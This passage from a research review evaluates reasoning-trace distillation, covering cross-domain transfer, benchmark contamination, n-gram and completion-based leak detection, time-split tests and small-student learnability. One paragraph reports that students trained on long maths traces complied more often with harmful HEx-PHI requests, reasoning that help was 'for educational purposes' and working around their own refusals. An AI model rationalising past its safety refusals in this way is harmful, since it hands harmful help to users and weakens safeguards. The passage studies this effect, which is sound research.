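Ren and colleagues also compared distillation with RLVR, using the same questions and number of updates. The distilled student did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on general abilities were mixed. The researchers caution that total computation differed and that RLVR is sensitive to its settings, so this doesn't mean distillation is better in general.

### What carried over to other domains

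To find out what the long traces contributed, Ren and colleagues trained a second student on the same data with the thinking removed, leaving only the teacher's short worked solution and answer. They trained a third on 20,000 long traces for Countdown, the number puzzle that Chandra and colleagues used. All three students started from the raw Qwen3-14B and received eight passes of training.

| Test | Base model (%) | Long maths traces (%) | Short maths solutions (%) | Countdown traces (%) |
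|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 |

Training on the short solutions is a rough control for format, because it teaches a model to lay out its work and state an answer. On HaluEval, it raised scores by 16.2 points, compared with 18.1 for long traces, so long reasoning added little there. The gains were 7.3 and 12.6 points on MMLU-Pro, 4.2 and 19.2 on GPQA-Diamond, and 2.8 and 17.6 on LiveCodeBench. Students therefore learned something beyond presentation from the long traces that helped with science and programming, although part of the gain may come from the extra tokens they write.

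For other base models, the control of training on short solutions accounts for more of the gain. The raw InternLM2.5-20B scored 20.9% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training on long traces raised this to 41.4%, and training on short solutions alone raised it to 35.7%, nearly three quarters of the gain. For the raw Qwen3-8B, long maths traces raised the LiveCodeBench score by 1.9 points and short solutions raised it by 2.7, so there is no sign that the long reasoning carried over to programming.

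New knowledge is a less likely explanation for the Countdown student's improvement. Its traces showed trial and error with a few numbers, yet its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on 20,000 programming traces, and it reached 60.3% on AIME, close to the 66.0% it reached with maths traces. The number puzzle and programming exercises could not have taught the model most of the mathematics it needed. It more likely learned to work for longer, backtrack and check its results, and applied these habits to mathematics it already knew.

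A gain across many domains is good evidence against memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the student gained a new capability in each one. When narrow traces produce gains in many subjects, the simpler explanation is often that training elicited abilities the base model already had. Comparing pass@k curves for the base model and the student on the untrained domains would help test this explanation.

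The same habits can carry over to tasks where developers don't want them. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, students trained on long maths traces complied far more often than their base models, while students trained on short solutions changed much less. Ren and colleagues found reasoning that justified helping, such as "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after short solutions and 6.3% before training. They suggest that the student had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

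### How many traces, and from which model

Comparisons of distillation and RLVR can use unequal amounts of training text. In Hou, Zhang and colleagues' *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), the RLVR model learned from eight attempts at each problem, while the first distilled students saw one correct solution to each. The base model was the raw Qwen2.5-7B, and all the training problems were mathematical.

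RLVR raised the average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8% to 43.8%. Students trained on about 15,000 solutions roughly matched the RLVR model in mathematics but scored lower on these twelve tests. Most of the gap closed when the researchers gave students about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the RLVR model had produced during training. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers closed the rest. This fits the earlier finding that a competent model's wrong solutions still contain many useful steps.

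With one solution per problem, the student also did better outside mathematics when trained on solutions from the RLVR-trained version of its base model than on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger but less closely related model. A mixture with 70% of its solutions from the RLVR model did better still. With about 138,000 solutions, the best mixture took 90% from the RLVR model, and the resulting student beat that model on the twelve tests.

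Hou and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that fine-tuning only memorises. The result does show that the training objective doesn't cause every failure to generalise. But the best-performing recipe requires training the RLVR model first, so the result is not evidence that traces from a separate, stronger teacher would generalise as well.

The researchers suggest that larger datasets help because they contain rarer solution methods. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in the training solutions and found 138. Larger datasets covered more of these methods, and students trained on more data used the rare ones more often on the other tests and solved more questions with them. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on one model's labels.

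Answer format affects these averages too. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the student trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%, and the RLVR model 45.7%. A score of 1.1% almost certainly means the scorer could not read most of the answers. MMLU-Pro alone contributes 3.7 points to the gap between the student and the RLVR model in the twelve-test average, so some of RLVR's apparent advantage may come from answers that were easier for the scorer to read.

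A loss outside the training domain can also come from the teacher. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports experiments with a Qwen3-8B student and several science-specialised teachers. One teacher had overfitted to its specialist task. Its student made the largest gain on that task but, like the teacher, did badly on others. A teacher whose training had limited this overfitting produced a student that still improved by 13.4 points on the task and kept more of its other abilities. If a student gets worse at programming, an evaluator should therefore check how well its teacher programs.

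### Students that ignore the prompt

Fixed training prompts may explain some of the unreadable answers. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied this with two games, including Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. They began by reproducing an experiment by Chu and colleagues, who popularised the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

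The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the researchers changed the names, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and explained them in the prompt. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained only on answers had solved 98% of the original puzzles, but its success rate fell to zero with the new names.

To find out why, they gave the student the prompt with numbers but accepted only the original words as answers, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The student could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

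They then trained students on random names for the moves, on reasoning traces, or on both. The traces came from a Qwen3-8B model they had trained on the game with RLVR.

| Training | Original names (%) | Numbers (%) | Random symbols (%) | Larger grid, two boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Bare answers, varied names | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| Traces | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
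| Traces, varied names | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| RLVR after brief fine-tuning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Varied names fixed the failures with new commands but did not help with harder puzzles. Traces did help with those, though the student was still unreliable when the names were random symbols. The student trained on traces with varied names did best on all four tests. Lin and colleagues selected each model's best checkpoint (a version saved during training) using the same scores they report, which somewhat inflates the results but can hardly explain a rise from 0% to 89%.

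These are variants of one game, so they don't show that a skill transfers from mathematics to another subject, but they do show how a student can fail a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure. If every maths prompt in a student's training data asks for a boxed number, the student may ignore a later request for "yes" or "no". That could explain the score of 2.3% on HaluEval, but someone would have to read the student's replies to check.

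### Designing a convincing test

An evaluator should choose several domains before training starts and report each score separately. At least one should require little step-by-step reasoning, such as instruction following, because a habit of writing long traces is most likely to do harm there. The base model should score well above guessing in each domain but leave room for improvement. If it scores below guessing, the evaluator needs to fix the prompt or the scorer before comparing the base model with the student.

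Evaluators should also run every test on the base model and the teacher. A second student trained only on the teacher's short solutions helps separate the effect of long reasoning from the effect of clearer answers.

Some test prompts should ask for an answer format that did not appear in the training data. If the student scores badly, the evaluator can mark the same answers again by the format it learned in training, as in the Sokoban experiment. A much higher second score means the student could still do the task but failed to follow the format instruction.

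A student may get worse outside mathematics before it gets better, so the evaluator should test more than one checkpoint. Training should continue until scores on separate practice problems, in mathematics and in the other domains, stop improving. The evaluator should then use those problems to select the checkpoint for the final test.

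## Contaminated training traces and problems newer than the data

Ren and colleagues trained a student on long maths traces, and it gained 17.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems. Those problems are very unlikely to have been in the maths traces. Mathematics tests, which distillation studies report most often, lack this protection and are open to contamination, meaning the presence of test problems, or close copies, in any data that shaped the student, its base model or its teacher.

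If test problems leak into the training traces, they raise only the student's score, and the increase looks like a gain from distillation. A leak that affects the base model and the student equally raises both scores and may leave the difference between them unchanged.

### How test problems reach a student

Base models learn from web text that includes competition problems posted with their solutions. A student's developers usually can't search this text, because another company collected it. Subtracting the base model's score from the student's removes some of the effect of memorised answers, but not always all of it. A base model may have memorised an answer and still fail to write it where the marking program checks. Training on well-organised traces could lead the student to write the memorised answer there, raising its score without improving its reasoning.

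Test problems can also appear in the question set, the list of problems that developers give to the teacher. Developers often assemble this list from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. If they do, the student trains on worked solutions to problems that evaluators later use to test it.

Developers may enlarge a question set by having a model rewrite existing questions or invent new ones. If the model starts from a test problem, or has memorised one, the new question can have the same idea and answer in different words.

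The teacher may also have memorised solutions. It can pass them to the student only through the traces it writes, so the risk is greatest when the question set includes test problems or close variants. Keeping only traces with correct answers doesn't remove these solutions, because a memorised solution usually ends in the right answer.

Developers can tune a student to a test without training on it, by using its benchmark scores to choose settings or select a model. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) count this as contamination.

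| Route | Does the leak also help the base model? | Does a text search of the training questions find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems in the base model's pretraining data | Usually | No |
| Test problems in the question set | No | Yes, if the wording is nearly unchanged |
| Test problems rewritten by a model | No | Often not |
| Solutions the teacher has memorised | No | Only if the matching question is there too |
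| Choosing settings or checkpoints by test score | No | No |

### Searching for shared text

The usual search compares n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. If $G(x)$ is the set of 13-grams in a test problem $x$, and $G(D)$ is the set of all 13-grams in the training questions, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(x) = \frac{|G(x) \cap G(D)|}{|G(x)|}.$$

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how researchers distilled small Qwen3 models using DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of about 17,000 maths problems. They needed separate problems for choosing between checkpoints. They rejected a candidate problem if at least half of its 13-grams appeared in DAPO-Math-17k or in one of their test benchmarks, or if its whole text matched a problem in those sets after simple clean-up.

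They chose one half as the threshold because a single shared 13-gram is weak evidence of copying. Many AIME problems end with the same request to find $m+n$, where $m$ and $n$ are relatively prime positive integers. Suppose a problem has 60 words, and therefore 48 13-grams, and its last 16 words are this stock ending, which contains four 13-grams. A rule that needed only one match would flag the problem as a copy of any other with the same ending, even though the ending accounts for an overlap of only 4/48, or 8%.

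The researchers found 54 of the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 in DAPO-Math-17k, so they used neither year. A student trained on DAPO-Math-17k and tested on AIME 2023 would mostly be answering questions it had trained on. The researchers also checked the 4,500 MATH test problems that are not in MATH500 and flagged 1,304, including 1,284 because of DAPO-Math-17k. The rule flagged none of the 153 problems they took from four competitions held in 2025.

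These counts describe candidates for choosing checkpoints, not the tests on which the researchers report results. But MATH500 comes from the same collection as the other 4,500 problems. Unless MATH500 was excluded from DAPO-Math-17k, about 29% of it, or roughly 140 problems, is probably among the training questions too. Comparing the two files would show whether it was excluded.

This kind of search easily misses paraphrases. Changing one word in the middle of a problem breaks all thirteen 13-grams that contain it. In the 60-word example, two changes that are far enough apart break 26 of the 48 13-grams and leave 46%, below the threshold. Changing every thirteenth word, four words in total, leaves no matches.

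Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, tested a 13-gram search on deliberately contaminated data. The results were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are contaminated with the share of contaminated items that are flagged. A perfect search scores 1. The 13-gram search scored 0.925 on exact copies, 0.40 on paraphrases and 0.165 on problems similar only in concept. A slower method, which finds questions with similar meanings and has GPT-4 compare them, scored 0.81 on the paraphrases. The experiment used only 450 benchmark questions, so the exact figures deserve caution, but the drop from copies to paraphrases matches the prediction from the arithmetic above.

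Counting conceptually similar problems as contamination stretches the term. A student is supposed to learn by practising on similar problems, even if it sometimes learns only a familiar pattern, and banning them would exclude most useful training data.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. DeepSeek-AI's ten-token rule, which covered test questions and their solutions, must have removed some questions that were not copies. A developer with hundreds of thousands of samples can lose those with little harm, whereas a missed copy may inflate the score. Including the solutions also helps, because a trace can contain the working for a test problem under a differently worded question.

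### Asking a model to finish the question

Researchers can test whether a base model has memorized problems even without its pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of each test problem, without a chat template, and let them continue by always taking the most probable next token. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly.

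Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were given only the opening of a MATH500 problem, "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". Qwen added the missing words, "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?", then worked through the problem and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question about divisors. The opening doesn't mention powers of 2, so Qwen could hardly have inferred the rest.

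The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC, 83 problems | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

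Llama's results provide a rough measure of how guessable the endings are. The newer tests add a second control, since the Qwen2.5 models came out before AIME 2025 and could not complete any of its problems from the first 60%. The comparison is less clear with 80% of each problem visible, because all three models completed 4% to 5% of the LiveMathBench problems, so some short endings can be guessed. A test's age alone doesn't determine the result, since Minerva Math is older and the Qwen models could barely complete any of it.

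Completing a question shows that the model remembers the question, not necessarily the solution. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems correctly after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen model scored 69.0% when it could read the whole question. If it had only reconstructed about 55% of the questions and then solved them at that rate, it would have scored about 38%. It may have scored higher because it had also memorised answers, because the problems it remembers are easier, or because near-exact reconstructions led to some correct answers.

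Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's answers to these truncated problems often contained coherent reasoning. A coherent trace therefore doesn't prove that a model worked out the solution, and a developer reading a teacher's traces may not notice that some came from memory.

DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the student's high score on MATH500 poorly predicts how it would do on new problems. The effect on the student's gain over the base model is harder to predict. Memorised answers raise the base model's score, which leaves less room for improvement and can make the gain look too small. But if the base model had memorised answers that it failed to present, and the student presents them, the gain looks too large.

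The second possibility casts doubt on results such as the large MATH500 gain that Yang and colleagues got from the same base model with ten worked solutions. The solutions may have elicited the model's ability to solve problems, but they may also have elicited some recall of the problems.

Wu and colleagues observed something similar in reinforcement learning. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH500 score but did not help Llama, and they attribute the rise to the model learning the expected format and then retrieving memorised answers. They tested this on newly generated arithmetic, such as

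$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.0004,$$

which no model can have seen. Rewards for accurate answers improved Qwen steadily on these problems, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. The contrast supports their explanation without proving it, because long calculations differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new.

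An evaluator can run the completion test on a student as well as its base model, but a low score is weaker evidence that the student hasn't seen the problem. Distillation trains the student to predict the trace and the answer, but not the question. The student could therefore memorise the solution to a test problem that appeared in its traces and still be unable to complete the question. A better test is to check whether the student gives the right answer when the question is truncated.

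### How much a leak adds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of contamination by deliberately putting test questions into the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning traces from a stronger model and averaged its scores on six mathematics and science tests. Clean traces raised the average from 27.2% to 38.4%. Adding traces for half of each test's questions raised it to 47.2%. The leak accounted for 8.8 of the 20 points the contaminated student gained, so an evaluator unaware of it would have credited distillation with almost twice its real effect. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clean traces added 18.6 points and the leak another 7.4.

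Several programs are designed to detect contamination from a model's outputs and token probabilities, without access to its training data. Wang and colleagues found these detectors unreliable on reasoning models, and in some settings little better than guessing. This is partly because training on traces also makes a student more confident on unseen problems of the same kind. A negative result from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a student is uncontaminated.

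### Problems newer than the training data

Time-split evaluation uses only problems that appeared after developers finalized the relevant models and training data, so evaluators don't have to detect leaks. For a distilled student, the problems have to be newer than the base model, the teacher and the traces.

DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student is a clear example:

| What shaped the student | Latest possible date |
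|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | September 2024, when Alibaba released it |
| Teacher (an intermediate version of R1) | January 2025, when DeepSeek released the student |
| Questions and traces | January 2025, for the same reason |

AIME 2024 took place in early 2024, before all three dates, so its problems could have leaked at any stage. The two AIME 2025 exams took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a study of distillation for language agents. Their problems are newer than everything that went into the student.

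If a student's weights are public and unchanged, testing it on problems published after its release rules out all three leaks, because everything that shaped the student came earlier. This is less certain for models that run only on a company's servers, because the company could update them. Balunovic and colleagues therefore run most of their tests within hours or days of a competition and mark any model released after it.

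The base model's announced knowledge cut-off is a poor substitute for these dates. Zhang and colleagues list a cut-off of October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released fifteen months later. A cut-off may describe only the pretraining text, while later training can use newer questions. A student can also learn from a teacher or a question set that is newer than its base model.

The dates of the questions matter more than the date the teacher writes its traces. A model finished in 2025 can write traces in 2026 without exposure to any 2026 problems, unless the question set includes them or the model can search the web.

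A test stops being clean when developers move to models released after it. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in April 2025, after AIME 2025, so that competition isn't a clean test for student models built on them. *USA* adds the 33-problem February 2026 edition of HMMT, a harder student competition run by Harvard and MIT. AIME 2026, on which Yu, Liang and colleagues' student models made small gains, would also be a clean test for most Qwen3 student models.

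A new benchmark can also contain old problems. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) built *InteractBench* from 322 programming problems in which a program must query a judging program for the information it needs. They plan to refresh the set twice a year, but the problems come from past contests, so an evaluator has to use each problem's own date, rather than the benchmark's, to check whether it is newer than the training data.

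### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

If a student scores worse on the newer competition, the older one may have leaked, or the newer one may simply be harder. Balunovic and colleagues use human results to tell these apart. Suppose a model scores 50% on AIME 2025, the same as a contestant at the 95th percentile, and the 95th-percentile score in 2024 was 55%. Without contamination, the model should score about 55% on AIME 2024. If it scores 70%, the extra 15 points suggest contamination.

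Many of the tested models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicts, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. On HMMT, which is less well known, the differences between the two years were much smaller.

Li, Cao and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher in their experiments with random digits and shuffled steps, and AIME 2024 was one of their four tests. Their students could have inherited the teacher's memory of that competition only if the teacher had written out those solutions, or very similar ones, in answer to the training questions. AIME 2025 would still have been a safer test.

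The human comparison also assumes that a competition harder for people is harder for models by a similar amount, which may not be true. Comparing each student with its own base model relies less on this assumption. If distillation taught a student only to recall leaked solutions, its gain over the base model should be large on AIME 2024 and close to zero on AIME 2025.

The table shows this comparison for students from three studies. The first row comes from Hu, Lu and colleagues, who trained on R1's responses to older AIME problems. The next two rows are Wang and colleagues' clean students. The Qwen3 students come from *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, which used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 as the teacher.

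| Base model and training | AIME 2024, before and after (%) | AIME 2025, before and after (%) | Gain in 2024 and 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1 traces | 16.8, 61.2 | 8.3, 50.0 | 44, 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, clean traces | 10.8, 23.5 | 2.5, 24.8 | 13, 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clean traces | 4.2, 18.3 | 0.0, 16.7 | 14, 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, teacher's solutions | 12.0, 27.7 | 9.2, 23.4 | 16, 14 |
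| Qwen3-1.7B, on-policy distillation | 12.0, 35.1 | 9.2, 22.8 | 23, 14 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, teacher's solutions | 2.1, 4.6 | 1.4, 6.8 | 3, 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, on-policy distillation | 2.1, 10.2 | 1.4, 14.7 | 8, 13 |

None of the gains disappears on AIME 2025. The first row is the strongest evidence, because the base model, the teacher and all the training questions predate the competition. That student kept 42 of the 44 points it had gained. It also improved greatly on HMMT February 2025, which is just as new. Memorised test problems can't explain much of this student's improvement, although elicitation and longer outputs still can.

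The Qwen3 rows show why a simple correction for difficulty would fail, though they aren't a proper time split. After training on the teacher's solutions, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while the 0.6-billion-parameter student did better. Their teacher scored 62.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.1% on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 apparently had more problems that a weak model could solve and more that a strong model couldn't, so no single number of points describes the difference in difficulty.

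With on-policy distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 9.5 points less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. A leak of AIME 2024 through the question set or the teacher could produce this pattern, but it is not the most likely explanation, because the 0.6-billion-parameter student had the same teacher and questions and gained more on AIME 2025. A smaller model may memorise less, which weakens this argument somewhat. The gap could also be chance, since each competition has only 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues found that averaging four runs gave stable scores for two of DeepSeek's students, but more runs can't show how the students would have done on a different set of 30 problems.

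### When scores do not fall after the cut-off

Evaluators often plot a model's accuracy by the month each problem appeared and look for a drop after the training cut-off. A clear drop suggests contamination if the problems did not get harder. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems.

Zhang and colleagues showed this with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions from theorems in some of the papers, then gave the questions to eight models. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cut-offs.

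When the researchers instead blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the newer abstracts. Drops this small could be noise, but three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points on a separate set of abstracts. Remembering the text evidently helped the models more with filling in a blank than with answering a newly written question.

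Rewriting had the same effect on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on its original problems, but no clear drop after o4-mini reworded 400 of them so that the same programs still solved them. Rewording doesn't always remove the whole drop. On multiple-choice questions about dated news events, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop only from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, to confirm that the source material could be in the training data without causing a drop. They picked 40 papers from that data and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a given answer. Among 10,000 sampled documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the newly written ones.

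A model may score about the same on older and newer rewritten questions for two reasons. Memory may give it little help with rewritten questions, in which case its score is fair even though its training data is contaminated. Or memory may help it with the older questions while the newer ones are easier, so the two effects cancel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may have produced easier questions. In either case, the model may still remember the exact wording of the original benchmark, so steady scores on rewritten questions don't show that its original score is fair.

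Comparing a distilled student's gain over its base model before and after the dividing date is more informative than comparing the student's scores alone, because when both models answer the same questions, a change in difficulty affects both, though not always equally. The dividing date should be the latest of the three dates that shaped the student. An earlier date would count some leaked problems as new, which would raise the student's score on the supposedly clean side and hide the drop.

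New contests can also reuse old problems, so a problem's contest date doesn't guarantee that it is newer than the training data. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 competition problems and found similar problems for eight of the 30 in AIME 2025, mostly the easier ones, and for one in HMMT. A model could have learned these long before February 2025.

Eight problems are worth 26.7 points, more than the whole AIME 2025 gain of several students in the table. Hu, Lu and colleagues' student solved an average of 15 problems, and its base model solved 2.5. In the worst case, where the student remembered all eight reused problems and the base model solved none of them, the student would still have improved, solving 7 of the other 22 problems compared with the base model's 2.5.

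## The same traces given to different base models

Researchers give the same traces to base models that differ in size, family or earlier training to find out how much of a student's gain came from the traces and how much from the model that learned from them. Testing on a competition newer than the training data can show that a student isn't repeating remembered answers, but it can't separate these two contributions. If the gain came entirely from the traces, the base models should improve by similar amounts, except where one is already close to the maximum score.

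The same traces often don't improve different base models equally. The ten-example recipe that added 26 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average added only 0.3 to DeepSeek-Math-7B's. One explanation is that the traces elicit abilities that only some base models have. Another is that a small model may have too few parameters to learn to write long traces well. A model may also reason worse when it has to write in another model's style.

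Distillation can improve a student's capability even if the same traces don't help a different base model, just as a reader who knows algebra can learn calculus from a textbook that is useless to someone who doesn't know algebra.

### Long traces and small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to MATH training questions. They trained each model separately on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and on short, ordinary step-by-step solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They kept only questions that both teachers had answered correctly, so both training sets covered the same questions. The table gives the students' averages on five maths tests and the difference on MATH alone.

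| Base model | Long traces (%) | Short traces (%) | Long minus short on MATH (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −2.1 |
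| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +0.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better after training on short traces than on long ones, and the reverse was true for every larger student. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap.

Two of the five tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have very few problems, and each student answered each problem only once, so a single AIME problem moves the average by two thirds of a point. Of the largest Qwen student's 13.7-point lead, 10.5 points come from solving nine more AIME problems and nine more AMC problems. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so its scores are much steadier. The sign of the difference on MATH is the same for all ten students, although two of the larger models' leads are too small to mean much.

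The researchers trained all the weights of the smaller students but used LoRA for the largest ones, with a learning rate ten times as high. That could affect how much the largest students gained. It can't explain where the sign changes, because the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, which already did better with long traces, were trained in the same way as the smaller ones.

The evidence that small students also need small teachers is weaker. Li, Yue and colleagues tested three pairs of teachers, each made up of a larger and a smaller model from the same family. For students with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the smaller teacher was better in 10 of 15 comparisons. For students with 1.5 billion or fewer, it was better in 8 of 9, but by less than two points in seven of those eight.

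Earlier training mattered as well as size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which had extra training in mathematics, lost much less from long traces than the general Qwen model of the same size. Raw pretrained models generally had a larger gap than their instruction-tuned versions. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small general models know too little mathematics to follow a strong teacher.

### Students compared with their own earlier scores

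All these comparisons are between distilled students. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated them for the six Qwen students, using the same data and training settings, and added each model's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the model worse at mathematics. When a small student did better with short traces than with long ones, it was often because the short traces had lowered its score by less.

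Other measurements fit this. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored about 68% on MATH after training on either kind of trace, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured its base model at 77.1% on MATH500, a sample of the same test. But in their tests, four students trained from that base model on other traces all scored higher than it did. The base model could benefit from distillation, so the loss came from this particular data and training recipe.

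The missing scores also affect how to interpret a remedy that Li, Yue and colleagues proposed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short ones. It averaged 45.9%, compared with 40.3% for a student trained only on long traces and 43.4% for one trained only on short traces. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 for the long-trace student and 576 for the short-trace student. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher in the same proportions gave 45.8%, about six points more than either teacher's solutions alone.

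Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixed-data runs had also used batches ten times as large. With $N$ examples, two passes through the data and batches of $b$ examples, the number of weight updates is

$$U = \frac{2N}{b}.$$

The ordinary runs had $b = 2$ and made $N$ updates, while the mixed runs had $b = 20$ and made $N/10$. If each update moves a well-trained model slightly further from a good starting point, a run with fewer updates will seem to have had better data. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the larger batches for both, a 7-billion-parameter student trained only on the large teacher's solutions did at least as well on MATH500 as one trained on the mixture. They didn't run this check on a mixture of long and short traces or on the 3-billion-parameter student, so mixing may still help in those cases, but the original comparison can't establish that it does.

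They then looked for tasks on which distillation does help. From BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning and language puzzles, they took 15 tasks on which the candidate teachers averaged over 30 points more than the untrained students. Each student learned from at most 150 traces per task. These are averages of the published scores over the 15 tasks:

| Base model | Before (%) | Short-trace teacher (%) | Long-trace teacher (%) |
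|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 47 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 67 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 83 | 83 |

The gains are approximate because the scores before training cover all the puzzles in each task, while the scores after training cover only the puzzles held out for testing. They are still far too large to be noise. All the models had the same worked examples in their prompts, so answer format is a less likely explanation than it would be if the prompts contained only the question.

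Even the smallest students did slightly better with the long-trace teacher, the opposite of the result in mathematics. But that teacher's students averaged only about 340 to 450 tokens per puzzle, so these tasks hardly test whether a small model can learn from traces of several thousand tokens.

One task tests whether a very small model can learn a procedure of several steps. Five people repeatedly swap objects, and the model must work out who ends up with what. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.6% before training, no better than guessing among five options. After training on 132 traces from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, it scored 99%. The test puzzles closely resemble the training puzzles, so the model may have learned a narrow routine that would fail if the structure changed. Still, before training it didn't carry out this routine even when it had worked examples to follow.

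Neither the large nor the small teacher was consistently better. On 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation consistently helped, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, but this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students. Most of these results come from one training run and about 100 test puzzles per task.

A much stronger teacher can outweigh that effect by supplying more usable traces. In one task, the model must supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence. Over three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 1% to an average of 50% with a 72-billion-parameter teacher, but only to 13% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher had solved more of the training puzzles and supplied 90 traces, compared with 49 from the smaller one. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only the 44 puzzles that both teachers had solved, the student scored 12%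 with either teacher.

### A dip after a few thousand traces

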